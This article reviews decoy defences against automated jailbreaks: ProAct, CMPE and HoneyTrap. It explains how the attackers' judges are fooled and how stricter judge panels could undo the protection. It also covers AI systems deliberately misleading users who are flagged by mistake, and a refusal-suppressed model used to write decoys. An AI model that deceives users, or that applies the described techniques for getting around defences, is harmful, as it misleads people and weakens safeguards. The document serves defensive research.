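1. A model reads the conversation and decides whether the user wants something harmful. If so, it sums up the topic in a few words.
2. Another model writes a decoy on that topic. It never receives the request itself, which makes it less likely to answer it.
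3. A surrogate judge, standing in for the attacker's own, decides whether the decoy looks like a real jailbreak. If it doesn't, the judge's reasons go back to the writer, which tries again.

This is much like PAIR's loop, except that the defender runs it and the attacker's judge is the target. In Zhao and colleagues' February 2026 revision of the paper, a refusal triggers the process, so the decoy replaces the refusal.

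Many of the decoys contain a string of emoji or hexadecimal characters, presented as the encoded instructions. On HarmBench requests, averaged over three judge models, emoji strings convinced the surrogate judge 81% of the time and hexadecimal strings 84%. The average was 91% when the decoy writer could choose any approach, and 89% in that setting with GPT-5, the strongest of the three judges. These decoys work only on judges that don't try to decode the string, because a short program could do so and show that it is meaningless.

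### Results by attack

The October 2025 version reports these success rates on 100 HarmBench requests. The DAGR attack tries diverse prompts, and X-Teaming spreads its request over a conversation.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | With ProAct | Llama-3-8B | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 57% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| TAP | 59% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| DAGR | 92% | 48% | 68% | 17% |
| X-Teaming | 100% | 62% | 86% | 49% |

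In the revised version, ProAct lowers the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 57% to 3% for PAIR and from 100% to 52% for X-Teaming. The two attacks that were weakest without ProAct almost never succeed against it, while the two stronger ones still succeed about half the time. One likely reason is that X-Teaming's early messages look harmless, which makes the attacker's intent harder to detect.

GPT-4.1-mini served as both the attacker's judge and ProAct's surrogate judge in these tests. That could have favoured the defence, since a decoy that fools a model once will probably fool it again. Zhao and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5 as the surrogate, but attack success only ranged from 17% to 20%, so sharing a model probably made little difference. Using a stronger model to write the decoys helped more, cutting attack success from 35% with GPT-4.1-nano to 19% with GPT-5.

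### How the decoys stayed out of the success rate

Zhao and colleagues say they took success rates from the attack programs' own reports. That is puzzling, because a program reports a success when it accepts a decoy, so ProAct should have raised the success rate.

Another of their tables shows that they must have removed the decoys from the reported success rate. It gives the share of successful defences in which the attack stopped because its judge had accepted a decoy. For PAIR on Qwen2.5-7B, using requests from AIR-Bench, this share was 80%. The reported success rate in the same setting was 0%, so every request counted as a successful defence. PAIR's judge must therefore have claimed success on about 80% of the requests, none of which the reported rate includes.

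The paper gives no rule for this correction. ProAct could have kept a record of the responses it wrote, and subtracting those would be reasonable if they were all harmless. The attacks' own judges still determine the remaining successes, and no separate final evaluator checks them, so the rates with and without ProAct may both include ordinary false positives.

Refusal matching would fail completely here, since a decoy contains no refusal. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore used language models to rate responses when they tested *HoneyTrap*, a similar defence for longer conversations. On their scale of 1 to 5, 2 meant misleading and 4 or 5 meant harmful. With GPT-4 as the target, about 6% of conversations contained a harmful response and 59% contained a misleading one. The second figure reflects only the judges' ratings, and the attacker may not have believed the responses.

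### Does a decoy work better than a refusal?

ProAct combines a detector with a decoy, and the detector alone would stop some attacks. Zhao and colleagues also tested the detector as an ordinary filter that refuses whatever it flags, so ProAct can be compared directly with that filter. The table shows their results for GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over AdvBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench.

| Attack | No defence | Detector with refusals | Detector with decoys |
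|---|---|---|---|
| DAGR | 88% | 55% | 34% |
| X-Teaming | 96% | 68% | 69% |

The table leaves out HarmBench because the paper appears to have swapped the HarmBench figures for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS. Without a defence, PAIR succeeds against GPT-4.1-mini on only 4% of HarmBench requests but on 45% to 75% of those from the other benchmarks. Against GPT-OSS, its success rate is high on HarmBench and low on the others.

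Decoys clearly helped against DAGR but not against X-Teaming. In a larger test on GPT-OSS with 3,817 AIR-Bench requests, however, decoys reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 88.7% without a defence to 53.9%, while the detector alone reduced it only to 86.6%. The benefit of decoys over refusals therefore seems to depend heavily on both the attack and the target.

Decoys can also strengthen other defences. On GPT-4.1-mini, a filter that checks the target's responses held X-Teaming's success rate to between 8% and 26%, depending on the benchmark. Adding ProAct lowered it to between 0% and 4%.

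### A model of the attacker's judge

Soosahabi and Namsani worked out in June 2026 how decoys should affect an attacker who can check only a few responses. Their model uses six rates:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | Share of prompts that would draw a harmful response if there were no defence |
| α<sub>D</sub> | Share of harmless responses that the defence flags by mistake |
| β<sub>D</sub> | Share of harmful responses that the defence misses |
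| α<sub>A</sub> | Share of harmless responses that the attacker's judge accepts |
| β<sub>A</sub> | Share of harmful responses that the attacker's judge rejects |
| γ | Share of decoys that the attacker's judge accepts |

The model assumes that the defence's and the judge's errors are independent, given whether the response is really harmful, and that the judge recognises every refusal.

A candidate is any response that the judge accepts. A real candidate is a harmful response from the target that the defence misses and the judge accepts, which happens with probability T = qβ<sub>D</sub>(1 − β<sub>A</sub>). A false candidate is a harmless response that gets past the defence and that the judge accepts, which happens with probability F = (1 − q)(1 − α<sub>D</sub>)α<sub>A</sub>.

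By Bayes' theorem, the judge's precision is the probability of a real candidate divided by the probability of any candidate:

$$\eta_{\text{refuse}}=\frac{T}{T+F}$$

If the defence sends decoys instead of refusals, some flagged responses also become candidates, which adds a term to the denominator:

$$\eta_{\text{decoy}}=\frac{T}{T+F+M}$$

Here M = γ[q(1 − β<sub>D</sub>) + (1 − q)α<sub>D</sub>] is the probability that the defence flags a response and the judge accepts the decoy sent in its place.

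The numerator stays the same because decoys don't stop the harmful responses that the defence misses. They only make those responses harder to find among the false candidates.

Suppose the attacker can check K candidates by hand. Each is real with probability η, so all K are false with probability (1 − η)<sup>K</sup>. This gives an upper bound on the attack success rate:

$$\mathrm{ASR}\le P(\text{at least one candidate})\times\left[1-(1-\eta)^K\right]$$

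### A worked example

Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 prompts, 20% of which would draw a harmful response from the undefended target. The defence misses 5% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The attacker's judge accepts 90% of harmful responses, 5% of harmless ones and 70% of decoys.

| Kind of response | Number | Accepted if the defence refuses | Accepted if it sends decoys |
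|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, missed by the defence | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 7,920 | 396 | 396 |
| Flagged and replaced | 1,980 | 0 | 1,386 |
| Total | 10,000 | 486 | 1,872 |

With refusals, 90 of the 486 candidates are real, a precision of 18.5%. With decoys, it is 90 of 1,872, or 4.8%. The chance of finding at least one real success then depends on how many candidates the attacker checks:

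| Candidates checked | Refusals | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 5% |
| 5 | 64% | 22% |
| 20 | 98% | 63% |

In this example, the attacker has to check on average about 5 candidates per real success with refusals and about 21 with decoys. The attacker does about four times as much checking with decoys, but can still succeed eventually by continuing to check.

### Can success really approach 100% under refusals?

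Soosahabi and Namsani conclude that as the number of prompts grows, attack success can approach 100% against a defence that refuses, but not against one that sends decoys. This seems to contradict the example, where an attacker who checks one candidate succeeds at most 19% of the time under refusals. More prompts would produce more candidates, but each would be no more likely to be real.

This is because their conclusion assumes the worst case for the defender, q = 1, in which every prompt would work if the defence didn't intervene. The judge then has no harmless responses to misclassify as successes. It also identifies every refusal, so its precision is 100% and checking one candidate is enough. The attacker only has to keep sending prompts until the defence misses one.

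When q is below 1, a fixed number of checks also limits success under refusals, unless the judge never accepts a harmless response. Decoys lower that limit. They make the most difference in the worst case, when q = 1. With the other rates unchanged, decoys would then reduce the judge's precision from 100% to 6.3%, and five checks would find a real success 28% of the time.

The worst case could occur if an attacker starts with prompts that already work on a similar unprotected model, since q could then be close to 1. But in a typical search, most attempts fail for reasons unrelated to a separate filter.

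The model also treats all candidates as equally likely to be real, although an attacker could check the highest-scoring ones first. It covers only one round of search, so it leaves out the effect of decoys on later prompts. That effect could make decoys more damaging to the attack than the formula predicts, and Soosahabi and Namsani leave it for future work.

### How CMPE writes a decoy

Soosahabi and Namsani's own defence is CMPE (Contextual Misdirection via Progressive Engagement). Each decoy consists of a cooperative opening, about 200 words of harmless text on the topic, and a follow-up question. A small model writes the harmless text by expanding a shuffled version of the words in the request. Shuffling preserves the topic but loses the instruction. A decoy for the forbidden onion soup recipe might promise to help, discuss onions and kitchens, and ask who is coming to dinner.

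The small model is a version of Llama 3 modified to suppress refusals, because ordinary safety-trained models often refused to process the requests. Soosahabi and Namsani also tried simply telling this model to write misleading answers. Some of the answers that the judge scored highest were actually harmful, so a carelessly designed decoy generator can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent.

Six judges scored decoys for 500 AdvBench requests, and each judge's average score was used to estimate how often it would accept a decoy. The estimates were 43% for HarmBench's classifier, 63% and 74% for two versions of StrongREJECT, 72% for the judge from an attack called GPTFuzz, 85% for PAIR's judge and 98% for Llama Guard 3. A researcher who used Llama Guard 3 as the final evaluator would therefore count almost every decoy as a jailbreak.

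### Testing CMPE against whole attacks

The most direct evidence comes from Soosahabi and Namsani, who ran complete attacks against protected models. They used PAIR, GPTFuzz and AutoDAN-Turbo, which stores and reuses successful strategies. Each attack tried the same 50 AdvBench requests on Vicuna-13B and on the Llama 3 model with suppressed refusals. Llama Guard 3 checked every response, and the defence replaced flagged responses with either a refusal or a CMPE decoy.

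Each run ended when the attack's own judge accepted a response as a success or the budget ran out. The team confirmed that the decoys the judge had accepted were harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 classified the other accepted responses, and people settled any disagreements.

| Attack and target | Claimed, refusals | Real, refusals | Claimed, decoys | Real, decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
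| PAIR, Vicuna | 8 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| PAIR, modified Llama 3 | 12 | 5 | 47 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz, Vicuna | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz, modified Llama 3 | 22 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, modified Llama 3 | 13 | 8 | 26 | 0 |

Over all 300 runs with each defence, real successes fell from 41 to 1 while claimed successes rose from 84 to 217, so the precision of the attackers' judges fell from 49% to about 0.5%. Unlike the ProAct study, this study separates claimed successes from real ones.

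Much of the effect came from early stopping. PAIR's runs on Vicuna averaged 45 of a possible 50 iterations with refusals but only 20 with decoys. The team checked only the response that ended each run and didn't resume runs that ended on a decoy. An attacker who noticed the decoy and carried on could recover some of the lost successes.

With decoys, 45 of AutoDAN-Turbo's 50 runs on Vicuna used up their budget without reporting a success. This is the closest the results come to showing how decoys affect the search itself. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest that the decoys corrupted the scores AutoDAN-Turbo uses to choose strategies. But real successes fell only from 3 to 0, which could easily be chance.

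### Attackers who expect decoys

An attacker who knows about decoys can use a stricter judge. Soosahabi and Namsani tested this with a modified version of PAIR on Vicuna. They instructed the judge to give low scores to cooperative responses with no usable content. When the judge initially rated a response as successful, the program sent the same prompt three more times, and at least two of the new responses had to pass.

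With refusals, this attacker got 5 real successes, the same as before. With decoys it got 2, while ordinary PAIR got none. The other 35 of its 37 claimed successes were decoys. Repeated scoring can remove a judge's random errors, but it helps much less here because the defence can detect the same prompt again and send another decoy. The difference between 2 and 5 successes in 50 is too small to show that decoys still protected the target from this attacker.

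Combining judges worked better in a simulation where an attacker accepted a response only if enough of the six judges gave it a high score. The last two columns give the upper bound on success in the worst case, q = 1, for a defence that misses 5% of harmful responses.

| Judges that must agree | Score needed | Decoys accepted | Harmful responses rejected | Bound, 1 check | Bound, 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
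| 3 of 6 | 0.7 | 71% | 3% | 7% | 29% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.7 | 42% | 10% | 10% | 41% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.9 | 8% | 18% | 35% | 88% |

Soosahabi and Namsani reply that a stricter rule also rejects real successes, and that checking five candidates in every round takes a lot of human time. The first drawback seems small. If the stricter rule rejects 18% of harmful responses instead of 3%, an attacker could make up the difference by sending about 18% more prompts. A real attack may require more than that, because the harmful responses in this simulation were unusually plain, and judges may miss more of those that a real attack produces. Even so, based on these figures, a good panel of judges could probably undo much of the protection.

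A person can quickly discard a rambling CMPE decoy, but the attack was meant to avoid having people read every response. Soosahabi and Namsani say that their model doesn't apply where an attacker can verify every attempt directly and easily, for example by seeing whether it yields a secret key.

Decoys can work even when verification is possible, if it takes long enough. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seeded 33 software projects with harmless code that looks vulnerable. They gave AI agents a fixed budget to find real flaws, which the agents had to prove by crashing the program. Verifying a suspected flaw took about 11 times as long as coming up with one. The decoys reduced the number of real flaws found by 39% to 60%, depending on the model. An agent warned that there might be decoys still found 37% fewer real flaws than one given the same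 warning but no decoys.

This supports the idea that decoys don't have to stay secret, but it probably overstates how well decoys work against jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues built their decoys around mathematical problems that are hard to solve without information only the defender has. ProAct and CMPE have nothing comparable to stop an attacker from recognising a useless answer.

### Users who get a decoy by mistake

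Soosahabi and Namsani point out that refusals and decoys can use the same detector, so its false alarms affect the same users. A user who is mistakenly refused knows it and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but one who gets a decoy may believe it.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The service would give misleading answers to about 1,000 ordinary users in order to mislead at most 100 attackers.

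Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that they didn't study the effect on ordinary users. They suggest that decoys may suit systems where programs interact with each other, and that chatbots may still need clear refusals. They also describe using decoys only after the defence detects repeated malicious prompts, which would spare a user who asks a single suspicious-looking question. In their experiments, however, the defence replaced every response that Llama Guard flagged.

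The other studies provide little evidence on this point. Zhao and colleagues found that ProAct lowered scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test, by at most two percentage points. Li and colleagues reported good ratings for HoneyTrap's answers in harmless conversations, but gave no ratings for the same models without the defence. Both studies used ordinary tasks such as writing and coding, which a detector is unlikely to flag. A better test would count how many harmless questions that look dangerous, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, get a decoy.

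Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, tried to reduce the harm of mistaking a legitimate user for an attacker. Their defence gives a safe answer and adds a question designed to draw out an attacker's intentions. A legitimate user could take this question as a request for clarification. Their test set contained no harmless conversations, so it couldn't show whether this works.

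### The honesty problem

Decoys also require an AI system to deceive. Soosahabi and Namsani answer that CMPE aims to disrupt automated judges, not to influence people. That justification is reasonable when only a program reads the response, but a provider often can't tell whether a prompt came from a program or a person. Even in an automated attack, a person may later read the result and act on it.

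Soosahabi and Namsani warn that teaching a general-purpose model when to mislead could also cause unintended hallucinations or confusing answers, and they suggest giving the job to a small separate model. The main model could then keep its training to answer truthfully or refuse openly, and the provider could log every decoy. Users would still have to trust that the system hadn't misclassified them as attackers.

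Outside testers can't see those logs, so they could report a decoy as a real jailbreak. A provider could let approved testers turn the decoys off, or tell them afterwards which responses were decoys.
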